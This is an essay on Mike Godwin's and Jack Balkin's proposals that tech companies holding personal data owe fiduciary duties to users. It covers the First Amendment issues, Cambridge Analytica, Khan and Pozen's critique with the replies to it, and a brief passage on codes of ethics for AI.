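# Mike Godwin on information fiduciaries, and fiduciary duties for AI systems that hold personal data

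## What an information fiduciary is

In November 2018 the American lawyer Mike Godwin argued in the online magazine Slate that companies such as Facebook should owe their users the duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. He took the central idea from Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale Law School, who calls such companies "information fiduciaries." Godwin had been the first staff counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, and then general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. He was working at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, when the article appeared, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Mike Godwin*.

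A fiduciary is a person or firm with a legal duty to act in the interests of someone who has had to trust it, such as a lawyer with a client. Most fiduciaries look after money or property. An information fiduciary, in Balkin's sense, is a company that owes fiduciary duties because of the personal data it holds about its users.

An information fiduciary owes duties of care, confidentiality, and loyalty. If a client tells her lawyer that she is getting divorced and has to sell her house within a month, the duty of care forbids the lawyer to harm her by handling that information carelessly, such as by leaving the file on a train. The duty of confidentiality requires the lawyer to keep the information secure and not to disclose it improperly, for example to a neighbor who wants to make a low offer. The duty of loyalty forbids the lawyer to use it for personal gain against her interests, so the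 lawyer must not buy the house cheaply through a cousin, even if the information otherwise stays secret. Gus Van Horn's *Professional Conduct Standards for Social Media* (2018) reproduces passages in which Godwin explained the duties in much the same way, saying that a company must keep data secure, must not use it negligently, and must not profit from it at the user's expense.

The comparison also involves two other legal concepts, standing and privilege. Standing is the right to bring or defend a claim in court, and Godwin hoped companies might have it on behalf of their users. Privilege lets people withhold certain communications, such as those between lawyer and client, from courts and investigators.

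### Balkin's argument

Balkin first set out the idea in a blog post of March 2014, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, and has restated it several times. The argument starts with users, who depend on search engines and social networks for things they can hardly do without and give them a great deal of personal information. Users cannot see what happens to that information because the companies keep their operations secret. Balkin (2015) makes both points in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, along with a third, that the companies encourage people to trust the service anyway.

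Clients of professionals are in the same position. A patient cannot easily judge a doctor's work or see what happens to the medical file, and the doctor invites the patient's confidence. The law therefore imposes duties on the doctor, and the patient can sue if the doctor breaches them. Balkin concludes that companies that put their users in this position should owe them the same kind of duties.

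Without such duties, a user's protection comes mostly from contract. The company deals with the user at arm's length and is bound by its terms of service, which it usually writes itself and often reserves the right to change. Balkin (2018) observed in *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* that if Facebook's obligations came only from its privacy policy, Facebook could remove them by rewriting the policy. Fiduciary duties would apply in addition to the contract. They would also "run with the data", meaning that a company could share data only with partners that accept the same duties, and would have to check that those partners kept to them.

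Balkin's 2014 post said that the law for Facebook or Google need not match the law of doctor-patient confidentiality. A company's duties should depend on the service it provides and the kind of trust it invites. Size does not determine whether a company is an information fiduciary, and having a search box on its website does not make it one.

This is why the duties would still allow targeted advertising. A doctor who sold patients' attention to drug companies would be in serious trouble, but social networks and search engines fund free services by showing targeted ads, and users more or less expect it. Balkin did not want to outlaw that, and in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) he distinguished between Facebook showing someone ads for shampoo and Facebook passing that person's data to outsiders who have no qualms about manipulation. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who developed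 the proposal with Balkin, made a similar distinction in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For*. Dog owners would still get ads for dog food, but the duty would rule out predatory advertising, such as promotions for payday loans.

The general rule, in Balkin's phrase, is that these companies "may not act like con artists." They may not win people's trust, collect their data and then use it to harm or manipulate them for the company's benefit. Designing a service to addict its users could also break the rule. For the many cases between the shampoo example and a con, Balkin's test is what consumers would reasonably consider unexpected or abusive, which leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides what consumers expect.

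### Why a First Amendment scholar chose this route

Congress could protect privacy more directly by restricting what companies do with personal data. Balkin worried that courts might strike down such restrictions, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, and courts may count the use of data as speech.

In the leading case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and disclosure of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." Bhagwat (2012) read this as a broad hint rather than a final ruling, but thought the implications for privacy rules "extremely troubling." A federal appeals court had reasoned similarly in 1999 about telephone companies' customer records. Balkin expected technology companies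 to use the same argument against any comprehensive federal privacy law.

Someone who happens to learn a stranger's secret may well have a constitutional right to publish it. The stranger's lawyer generally has no such right, because the lawyer learned the secret within a relationship of trust. Balkin argued that information exchanged within such a relationship is not part of public discourse, so the government has more room to regulate what the fiduciary does with it. If Facebook has this kind of relationship with its users, a law against betraying their trust looks more like malpractice law than censorship.

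Balkin's argument therefore depends on which relationships count as fiduciary, and he accepted that the First Amendment cannot determine this. Legislatures and courts have to decide by analogy, considering how much people depend on a business and how far they have to trust it. He argued that the category is not limited to the old professions, because some fiduciary obligations arose long after the First Amendment was ratified in 1791.

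The same reasoning would help protect users' information from the government. Under the "third-party doctrine," which Balkin traced to the Supreme Court case *Smith v. Maryland*, people can lose constitutional protection against searches of information they have given to someone else. Balkin thought users could reasonably expect a fiduciary not to hand over their information, and that investigators should therefore need a warrant, or at least a very good reason, to get it.

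A recent decision complicates the analogy to professionals. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, in March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counselor challenging Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that the ban likely violates the First Amendment when applied to certain forms of talk therapy, according to Den Haese's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that governments would find it harder to defend medical regulation by citing the special status of professional speech. Others think the ruling is narrow. Brad Jacob, a law professor at Regent University, called it an "extraordinarily easy case" in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation*, because Colorado had restricted the therapist's speech based on viewpoint.

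The core of Balkin's argument probably survives *Chiles*, because Colorado's law concerned what a counselor tells a client, while Balkin's duties concern what a company does with information its clients have given it. A rule against leaking a patient's file doesn't favor any viewpoint. His argument would be more vulnerable if courts went on to deny that professional relationships have any special status in free-speech law.

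### The election that nobody would notice

The duty of loyalty is the least familiar of the three when the fiduciary is a website. Its best-known illustration is in Zittrain's (2014) New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. In it, Zittrain imagines that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, favors one candidate in a close election. Facebook can predict its users' politics from the pages they "like," so it shows a reminder to vote to tens of millions of people but not to those likely to support the other side. Facebook has not lied or leaked any data, and the users it left out, who have the most reason to complain, never learn that there was a reminder.

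Part of this had already happened, without the partisanship. On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, researchers from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego ran an experiment on every American adult who opened the site. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe three randomly assigned groups:

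| Group | Users | What they saw at the top of the news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Social message | 60,055,176 | Encouragement to vote, a polling-place link, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and up to six pictures of friends who had |
| Informational message | 611,044 | The same, without the friends' pictures |
| Control | 613,096 | No message |

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout in the social-message group was 0.39 percentage points higher than in the control group. The message without friends' faces made no measurable difference. This matters for Zittrain's argument because the effect on turnout depended on Facebook knowing who users' friends were.

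Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 340,000 voters, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through their close friends. (Zittrain's article adds the 340,000 to the 60,000, but the 340,000 already includes them.) The estimate covers only people whom the researchers could match to voting records, so the true number may have been higher. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the study at the 2012 presidential election and estimated about 270,000 extra votes, although the direct effect was statistically significant only after they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

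These effects are small. The 2010 total was about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. Facebook chose the groups at random, so there is no reason to think it helped either party. A selective reminder could decide only a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, where a 537-vote margin gave George W. Bush the presidency.

Zittrain doubted that existing remedies would work. Users cannot compare their feed with a neutral one, and Facebook's terms already let the company arrange the feed as it likes. A law dictating how companies arrange feeds would conflict with their First Amendment rights. He preferred to offer companies incentives to become information fiduciaries voluntarily. Financial professionals in the United States have a similar choice between being advisers, who must not put their own interests above their clients', and brokers, who at the time had no such duty. A company that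 opted in would give up any personalization that served its own ideological goals. It might also have to keep an automatic record of each new use of personal data and let users see their results without personalization. In return, it could get tax breaks or legal immunities.

### The grand bargain and the Facebook scandal

Two years later, Balkin and Zittrain (2016) proposed a more definite inducement in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, an article for The Atlantic. Federal law would override a wide range of state and local privacy laws for companies that accepted the duties of information fiduciaries. Those companies would guarantee security and privacy, disclose breaches, and share data only with firms that agreed to similar rules. Google Maps, for instance, could not send a driver past an IHOP on the "best route" because IHOP had paid it $20.

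Balkin and Zittrain modeled their proposal, the Digital Millennium Privacy Act, on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if the sites promptly remove material when its owner complains. A company that declined the offer would still face each state's rules, so it would be no worse off than before. They thought many companies would accept, because complying with differing state laws was already a burden and Microsoft had said it was open to a single federal law. Making the duties voluntary also gave Balkin a second answer to the First Amendment problem, since Congress would be offering companies more protection than the Constitution requires and asking for something in return. Balkin and Zittrain admitted that how much users gained would depend on the duties Congress wrote.

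Mostly law professors discussed the idea until the spring of 2018, when newspapers reported how Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook data. A data scientist, Aleksandr Kogan, had paid people a small sum to take a personality quiz through their Facebook accounts. Facebook's rules at the time gave him data on the quiz-takers and all their friends, so about 300,000 quiz-takers gave him access to the profiles of some 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, in violation of Facebook's policy. Facebook found out in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not make sure that it was.

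Balkin thought Facebook had breached all three duties. It had breached care and confidentiality by not vetting or auditing the people it shared data with, and loyalty by letting outsiders manipulate its users as part of a business it profited from. He thought the real scandal was how ordinary the arrangement had been, since Facebook had given many other companies access on similar terms.

Zuckerberg called the affair a "breach of trust" between Facebook and its users. Balkin, in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces that Facebook is an Information Fiduciary*, took that as an acknowledgment that Facebook was an information fiduciary. He conceded that Facebook had not agreed to any particular legal rules, and he did not read the statement as an admission of liability for breach of confidence or fiduciary duty. He was sure Facebook's lawyers would deny such liability in lawsuits. On April 10 Zuckerberg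 apologized again, before 44 senators in a five-hour hearing, according to PBS's *What we learned from Zuckerberg's testimony, and what we still don't know* (2018). Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii raised the concept of an information fiduciary with him. Godwin's article in Slate followed that November.

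## Godwin's case for a professional code of data ethics

Slate published Godwin's article on November 16, 2018, under a headline calling for companies like Facebook to "Safeguard Your Data Like Lawyers and Doctors Do." It is very probably the same piece as RealClearPolicy's *It's Time to Reframe Our Relationship With Facebook*. Two days earlier, the New York Times had described how Facebook's leaders stalled and deflected their critics. Godwin advised Mark Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to stop responding with spin and work on a new legal framework that would restore public trust.

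Godwin had Balkin's framework in mind. In the passages that Gus Van Horn reproduces, he left open whether companies would adopt it or Congress or the courts would impose it. In his later writing, he proposed that the industry first agree on a code of ethics, as doctors and lawyers once did, which legislatures might then write into law. He also wanted the duties to cover people who had never signed up for the service, and he wanted companies to be able to fight for their users in court with the help of a legal privilege.

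Godwin came to data ethics as a free-speech lawyer who had helped craft the arguments that defeated the Communications Decency Act's controls on online speech in the 1990s, as Reason's *How To Fix Social Media and Democracy* recounts. Civil libertarians of that generation mostly worried about governments. In R Street's *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It (Part 1)*, the first of three essays that followed the Slate article, Godwin wrote that focusing on governments was now too simple. A newspaper has good reason to stand by its writers, but a platform has little reason to fight for any one user's post and may earn more from advertisers by taking it down. He thought fiduciary duties could correct those incentives, as they do for lawyers and doctors.

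### What companies would owe, and to whom

The fullest list of duties is in *A Facebook request* (Godwin, 2019), an op-ed that the Los Angeles Times ran on April 30, 2019. Facebook was about to pay a multi-billion-dollar fine over privacy, and Zuckerberg had invited governments to write rules for it. Godwin replied that Zuckerberg should be "aiming higher" and called for an industry-wide code of ethics.

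Godwin extended the duty of care to cover what companies show people, so that they would not show false or misleading content or ads. The duty of loyalty would forbid a company to put its own interests ahead of the well-being of the people whose data it holds. The duty of confidentiality, which Godwin thought was perhaps the most important, would forbid sharing a person's data with other companies without that person's "knowing, particular consent." Governments could get data only by requesting it in a way that respected due process and international human rights.

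Some of this is stricter than Balkin's version. Balkin's rule against acting like a con artist allows a lot of ordinary advertising, whereas a company that may never put its own interests first would have trouble justifying most of the ads it shows. The ban on misleading content also goes well beyond the handling of data, since a social network could obey it only by checking what its users post.

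Godwin's larger change was to extend the duties to everyone. In an earlier Techdirt essay, *Everything That's Wrong With Social Media Companies and Big Tech Platforms*, he had distinguished between what people post on Facebook and what Facebook infers about them. Someone who closes her account can take her photographs, but Facebook probably keeps some of its inferences and might share them with other companies or governments. People who never joined are worse off, because Facebook collects data about them too and they have no account to close. When a user uploads her phone contacts, the company gets the numbers of friends who never agreed to anything. Godwin accepted that Facebook can't entirely avoid this, but argued that it should treat non-users the same as users.

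Covering non-users is fair to them, but it fits badly with the theory Godwin was borrowing. In Balkin's theory, companies owe duties because they invite people to trust them, and a person who has refused to join Facebook has not trusted it with anything. The duty would have to rest solely on the company's holding that person's data. This isn't a problem for a voluntary code, since the First Amendment doesn't stop companies from promising to behave well. But if a legislature enacted the code, Balkin's defense of the law would depend on a relationship between the company and the person, which a court might not find for non-users.

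### A code that no company can rewrite

Facebook had meanwhile set up an Oversight Board, a nominally independent tribunal, to review its decisions about content. Godwin kept asking people connected with the board whether it would deal with misuse of private information, and they kept telling him that wasn't its job. He thought separating content from privacy made no sense, because manipulators were using people's data to decide what to show them.

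Godwin thought the professions had already solved this problem. A lawyer generally has to tell her client the truth and keep the client's secrets, so a single relationship governs both what she says and what she does with what she knows. In his May 2020 Techdirt article *In Search Of A Grand Unified Theory Of Free Expression And Privacy*, Godwin proposed a fiduciary code as the "seed" of a similar arrangement for technology companies.

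He insisted that the code come from outside any single company. A company that writes its own ethical rules can rewrite them, he argued, which is the same problem Balkin saw in privacy policies. When several companies share a code, outsiders can hold each of them to a standard it cannot change alone. An industry can also weaken its own code, so Godwin wanted governments, users and others to be able to tell the industry that its standards were still too low. In the op-ed he suggested open international forums for this, modeled on the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum, and said companies should be ready to amend the code in response.

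Godwin had practical reasons for not starting with legislation. Companies can adopt a code without waiting for Congress. Regulation also tends to suit the largest firms, which can afford to comply with almost any rule. He mentioned a cynical reading of Zuckerberg's request for rules, in which Facebook would comply more easily than its competitors and then cite its compliance whenever anyone complained.

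When readers asked how anyone would enforce such a code, Godwin answered in the comments on Techdirt. He said the pressure would at first come from reputation. A common standard would let the industry and its customers recognize a company as unethical, which costs most companies money. Legislatures could later turn the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty into law. Later still, companies bound by those duties might be able to represent their users in court or before Congress. He did not want licensing boards at any stage, because he thought having to ask permission before building something would stifle innovation.

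### Can a code work without licenses?

Medicine and law are awkward models for a scheme without licensing. Godwin noted in the op-ed that state governments required doctors and lawyers to follow their codes to hold a license. A lawyer who steals from a client can lose her livelihood, a much stronger sanction than a bad reputation.

History still gives Godwin some support, because in medicine the code came first. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, when few states effectively required doctors to have a license, and compulsory licensing spread only later in the century. It's unclear whether the code did much for patients in the meantime. It restricted members from consulting with homeopaths, their competitors, and told patients that their obedience to the doctor should be "prompt and implicit." Law doesn't fit Godwin's sequence, because judges were admitting and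 disbarring lawyers long before the Alabama State Bar Association adopted the first statewide code of legal ethics in 1887.

Godwin used journalism as his example of an unlicensed profession with a code of ethics. Anyone can be a journalist in the United States, yet the Society of Professional Journalists has a code, and reporters broadly agree that they must not expose a source they have promised anonymity. Godwin conceded that the law doesn't enforce this code as it does the medical and legal ones, and that many journalists break it, as many doctors and lawyers break theirs. He thought it still had some force, partly because a reporter with a record of careless ethics makes a poor witness in a libel suit.

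A source whose identity is exposed, however, usually knows what happened. In 1982 a Minnesota political operative named Dan Cohen gave reporters at two newspapers damaging records about a candidate in return for a promise of anonymity. Editors overruled the reporters and printed his name, and he lost his job that day. Cohen knew who had wronged him, and other sources could take their secrets elsewhere. Facebook's users generally can't see what the company does with their data, and Godwin recognized in his R Street essay that leaving a dominant platform may be very hard. Reputation is therefore likely to restrain Facebook less than it restrains a newspaper. Even Cohen got his compensation by suing over the broken promise. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the First Amendment did not bar his claim, and he eventually recovered $200,000.

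Cohen's lawsuit suggests a better argument for Godwin than the one he made. A voluntary code can gain legal force without a licensing board if companies publicly promise to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking their privacy promises. When Godwin wrote his op-ed, Facebook was expecting a fine for violating an earlier FTC settlement over that kind of deception. The fine came to $5 billion. But this approach works only if the promise is definite, because a company that has promised to be "loyal" can easily dispute what it meant. A company can also withdraw from the code unless a statute binds it.

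Journalists share an ethical standard without needing licenses, but their example doesn't show that such a standard would protect users who cannot tell when a company has broken it. Godwin's plan probably needs its second stage, the statute, more than his praise of voluntary codes implies.

### The NAACP's membership lists

Godwin proposed that companies accepting these duties would, in return, gain standing to defend their users against the government. His precedent was the 1958 Supreme Court case *NAACP v. Alabama*.

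Two years before the decision, Alabama's attorney general had sued to stop the NAACP, the civil-rights organization, from operating in the state, arguing that it had never registered there as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP eventually produced nearly everything except the names of its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

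The Supreme Court sided unanimously with the NAACP. People normally have to assert their own rights in court, but a member who came forward to defend her anonymity would have lost it by doing so. The Court therefore let the organization assert its members' rights, because it and its members were "in every practical sense identical." It also ruled that Alabama could not have the members' names. Members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosure would frighten people away from the organization, and the state had no sufficient reason to demand it.

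Godwin described the NAACP as a "platform" for political speech, just as Facebook and Twitter are today. The comparison is very good in one respect. If officials want to know who runs an anonymous account, they will ask the company. The account's owner may never hear about the request, and if she does, she can hardly challenge it in court under her own name without revealing her identity. The company is often the only one who can object for her.

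But Facebook and its users are not "identical" in any practical sense. People joined the NAACP because they shared its cause, and exposing them would have severely weakened it. A social network must also satisfy advertisers and regulators, and it may find it cheaper to hand over the data. Godwin's case for fiduciary duties starts from this conflict. If platforms' interests already matched their users', as the NAACP's matched its members', there would be much less need for such duties.

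He could reply that the duties would let users trust a company whose interests differ from theirs. A lawyer's interests differ from her client's too, but the client can trust her to guard his secrets because the law punishes her if she doesn't. That seems right, and it makes the lawyer a better model for Godwin than the NAACP. It also means that the duties have to be binding before a company can claim to speak for its users. Otherwise Facebook could invoke their rights when that suited it, for example to fight a privacy law that most of them wanted, and stay silent when it didn't. Godwin's proposal allows for this because he put advocacy in court last.

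American courts have already let companies defend their customers' privacy in some cases without relying on a fiduciary theory. In 2010 a federal judge in Seattle ruled, on First Amendment grounds, that North Carolina's tax department could not make Amazon reveal which customers had bought which books and films. In 2017 the same court let Microsoft challenge, on its own behalf, orders that stopped it from telling customers when the government had searched their email. But Microsoft could not assert the customers' Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches, because the judge held that those rights are personal. Fiduciary status would be most useful in cases like Microsoft's, but *NAACP v. Alabama* concerned freedom of association, so a court could follow it and still refuse to let a company assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

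### A privilege for user data

A company with standing could still lose in court. In Techdirt's *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It (Part 3)*, Godwin added that an information fiduciary should have "some kind of privilege against routine disclosure of user information." The duty of confidentiality would stop a company from volunteering user data, and the privilege would let it refuse official demands for it.

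He had explained the need for this in Techdirt's *Our Bipolar Free-Speech Disorder And How To Fix It (Part 2)*. Governments have demanded user information from every successful platform that lets people express themselves, and the platforms usually know far more about their users than telephone companies ever did. The third-party doctrine lets officials obtain much of that information. Godwin doesn't consider the government neutral between companies and users, because it may want companies to collect more data so that it can ask for it.

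Godwin said that doctors and lawyers already have such a privilege, but it does not come automatically with fiduciary duties. Federal courts recognize one for lawyers and, since 1996, for psychotherapists, but no general one for other doctors, who rely mostly on state statutes. Congress or the states would probably have to create a privilege for technology companies and decide its scope. The lawyer's privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, while a platform holds messages, locations, purchases and guesses about people's politics. Godwin's word "routine" suggests that investigators with a good reason could still get data, but he did not say what reason would be good enough.

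Godwin also did not say who would control the privilege. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. If the platform held the privilege, Facebook could waive it to please a government, or use it to withhold records from a user who was suing the company.

### AI and the age of quack medicine

Godwin returned to the professional model in May 2024, this time for artificial intelligence. Brin, Hanson, Godwin and several other writers each offered a comparison for AI in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short essays in the magazine Reason. Godwin compared it to the beginnings of modern medicine.

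Godwin wrote that in the early nineteenth century, medical science was advancing quickly, anyone could sell a cure, and patients rarely knew enough to tell serious physicians from quacks. Professional societies responded with codes of ethics, which gave doctors fixed standards while medical knowledge kept changing. Godwin thought AI was at a similar stage. Buyers could not reliably tell good work from confident invention, and AI systems with access to the internet also posed risks to privacy and copyright. He wanted a consensus on ethical AI practice, starting with "do no harm" and including autonomy, privacy and equity, before society decided "whether—and how—to regulate."

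The essay mentions neither Balkin nor fiduciaries. Its principles come from medical ethics and do not include loyalty, the duty that bears most directly on a company that profits from its users' data. Godwin also gave the early codes too much credit by tracing informed consent and respect for patients' autonomy back to them. The 1847 code called for patients to obey their doctors, and informed consent became central to medical ethics only in the second half of the twentieth century, because of court rulings and research scandals.

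## Objections to the proposal and the replies

Few people responded in print to Godwin's own articles. RealClearPolicy carried an excerpt, and readers on Techdirt asked who would enforce his code. The blogger Gus Van Horn liked the idea of a voluntary code but opposed turning it into a legal duty. In May 2019 Godwin and Balkin appeared together on the Tech Policy Podcast episode *Everything You Wanted to Know about Information Fiduciaries*, which covered whether fiduciary duties could help. Other proposals ranged from self-regulation to breaking up the largest companies.

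Balkin's theory drew far more attention than Godwin's code. By early 2019 Zuckerberg had sounded supportive, and lawmakers from both parties were interested. Then David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, wrote in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog, that he and Lina Khan thought the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair." Khan was then an academic fellow at Columbia and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) agreed with Balkin that the law should do more about dominant platforms, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the way to do it. They were criticizing Balkin's theory, with Facebook as the main example, rather than Godwin's code.

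### Users and stockholders

Khan and Pozen argued that new duties to users would divide the loyalties of Facebook's directors. Facebook, like most large American technology companies at the time, was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to act in the interests of the corporation and its stockholders. Khan and Pozen argued that what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its stockholders. Addictive use, divisive posts and weak privacy norms all help the business, and putting users first would reduce all three. Directors would then have to betray the stockholders or weaken the duties to users, and Khan and Pozen expected them to do the latter.

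They also rejected the optimistic reply that treating users well is profitable in the long run. If it were, they argued, Facebook would already be doing it. Facebook's results fit their argument. Free Press noted in *The Real Zuckerberg Challenge* (2019) that after a year of scandals, the company's profit for the last quarter of 2018 rose 61 percent to nearly $6.9 billion.

The fullest reply is Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, first distinguished the company from its directors. Facebook would owe duties to users under Balkin's proposal, while its directors owe duties to Facebook and its stockholders under Delaware law, so neither would owe two conflicting sets of duties.

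Directors' duties are also looser than Khan and Pozen implied. Under the "business judgment rule," courts presume that directors acted in good faith for the company's benefit, and they almost never second-guess a decision that might eventually help stockholders. The famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan case in which Henry Ford had more or less testified that making money was incidental to his company's purpose.

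Tuch's most important point is that directors must keep the company within the law. Delaware courts consider directors disloyal if they knowingly make the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. So if Congress required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors' own duties would require them to obey. Banks can already owe fiduciary duties to their clients. When the failed toy retailer eToys sued Goldman Sachs, which had managed its stock offering, New York's highest court let it pursue a claim that Goldman had owed it such duties. Nobody in the case suggested that the directors' duties to Goldman's stockholders prevented this. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) likewise describes his model as fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders.

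Tuch's legal argument is stronger, and later litigation hasn't weakened it. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder's suit claiming that the directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, should protect investors' wider portfolios and not just Meta's value. The ruling supports Khan and Pozen's premise that directors work for their own firm's stockholders, but it doesn't permit directors to break the law to benefit those stockholders. Stockholders took Zuckerberg and other Meta directors to trial in July 2025 for allegedly letting Facebook violate an earlier privacy settlement with the FTC, and the parties settled on the trial's second day.

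In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue that Delaware law already contains a kind of data loyalty. If a company can't operate without personal data, its directors must make sure it obtains and uses the data lawfully and in a way it can sustain if the law changes. But directors owe this duty to the corporation, so a user whose data the company has misused can't sue for its breach.

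Khan and Pozen's objection still has some practical force. Pozen told Andy Fitch in a Los Angeles Review of Books interview that stockholders would keep winning unless a reform left directors "no legal choice" on a business matter. A vague duty leaves directors plenty of choice, and they can honestly prefer the interpretation that brings in more revenue. The business judgment rule would probably protect directors who followed a voluntary code like Godwin's, but it would also protect those who dropped the code when it became expensive.

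### The advertising business

Khan and Pozen's next objection was that a company can't be loyal to people it profits from watching. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, but Facebook doesn't need to track a user across the internet to let her message her friends. Khan and Pozen called the data "the price Facebook has chosen to set." They cited surveys in which over two-thirds of users didn't know that Facebook collected data to classify their interests and traits, so it is hard to say those users agreed to it. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has a reason to collect as much as it can. Khan and Pozen saw no way to make such a company loyal without dismantling its business model, which Balkin had refused to do.

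Tuch replied that conflicts of interest are often why the law imposes fiduciary duties. Goldman manages over $1 trillion for its customers and knows about planned mergers and large trades from which it could profit, and the law makes it a fiduciary in much of its business. If Facebook can't meet a fiduciary standard today, it would have to change. Tuch thought Khan and Pozen should welcome this, since they wanted Facebook's business to change.

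Goldman is a weaker example than Tuch needs, however. Tuch acknowledged that large banks had kept their business models mostly intact despite their conflicts, apparently in part because clients consent to conflicts, contracts narrow the duties, and courts don't always enforce them. A corporate client with its own lawyers can give real consent, but a Facebook user would click "I agree," which is the problem Balkin set out to solve. Tuch also conceded that nobody could tell how much the duties would change Facebook without knowing what they contained.

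Balkin's position seems to have become firmer. He had earlier reassured readers that ordinary targeted ads could continue, but in his 2020 essay he predicted that the fiduciary model would "transform existing business models."

Other defenders thought Khan and Pozen had attacked the analogy too literally. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who had proposed in a 2004 book that companies holding personal data be treated as fiduciaries, wrote on his TeachPrivacy blog that he had wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not apply that law directly. Harold Feld made a similar point in *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, published by the LPE Project. He noted that no court had recognized an information fiduciary without a statute, and he valued Balkin's idea as a framework for writing one. This reply answers most objections based on the differences between Facebook and a doctor. It also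 means that calling companies fiduciaries settles very little about their duties, so legislators have to spell them out.

### The First Amendment again

Khan and Pozen also doubted that fiduciary status would help a privacy law survive in court, which was one of Balkin's main reasons for proposing that status. Pozen pointed to *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category. He added that the precedents most helpful to Balkin involve close personal relationships, but Facebook has billions of users. The 2026 *Chiles* ruling strengthens this doubt, even if Balkin's core argument survives it.

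In his 2020 essay, Balkin offered another route. Federal law gives online companies broad immunity from lawsuits over what their users post. Balkin argued that the First Amendment doesn't require all of that immunity, so Congress could reserve it for companies that accept fiduciary duties to their users and to "any persons whose data they collect." That would include the non-users Godwin wanted to protect. Because non-users never placed their trust in the companies, the legal basis for the duties would be the companies' bargain with Congress. Courts limit the conditions the government can attach to a benefit, so companies would probably challenge this law too.

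### Breaking up Facebook

Khan and Pozen's main objection seems to have been political. They blamed most of the harm on Facebook's business model and market dominance, and feared that a fiduciary law would weaken the pressure for reforms aimed at either. Pozen accepted that Congress could in theory pass both a fiduciary law and those reforms. He doubted that it would, because fiduciary duties appeal to people as a light-touch solution, while breaking up a company means a political fight. He said Zuckerberg's interest in the idea "alone should give pause" to anyone who wanted to keep a breakup possible. He also called Balkin and Zittrain's grand bargain a "raw deal for the public," because it would override state privacy laws and put little in their place.

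Khan and Pozen suggested comparing platforms to public infrastructure and data to pollution. Both comparisons lead to measures that don't depend on a company's loyalty to anyone. Governments have long required railroads and utilities to serve everyone on equal terms, and have limited what other businesses those companies can enter. If personal data is more like pollution, the government could tax companies for collecting it or make them liable for "spills."

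Tuch explicitly left this objection aside. Balkin replied that his model does not replace antitrust law and that reformers need both. Privacy rules alone would leave a few companies with too much power, but competition alone could make privacy worse, for instance if more companies competed to sell the same targeted ads. His 2020 bargain would also require platforms to work with other companies' applications and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

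Khan and Pozen's prediction remains largely untested because Congress never passed a fiduciary law. The government did try to break up Facebook, now Meta, while the fiduciary idea was popular. The FTC sued in December 2020 to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

EFF, where Godwin was once staff counsel, shares some of Khan and Pozen's worry but still supports fiduciary rules. It wants customers to be able to sue companies that break the rules, and it would fully or partly exempt small companies so that the rules don't entrench the large ones. But it supports fiduciary rules only if they don't replace other privacy laws. They suit a social network better than a credit agency, which has no direct relationship with the people it tracks, and they may do little to limit how much data a company collects in the first place. EFF therefore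 also wants companies to get consent before collecting data, and it opposes any federal law that overrides stronger state ones. That opposition rules out the grand bargain, but EFF could still accept most of what Balkin wanted.

### Loyalty without the fiduciary

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2022) try to specify what a company would have to do. They borrow loyalty from fiduciary law but propose a separate duty for privacy law. It would arise when people expose themselves to harm by trusting a company that invites their trust and controls both their data and what they see online.

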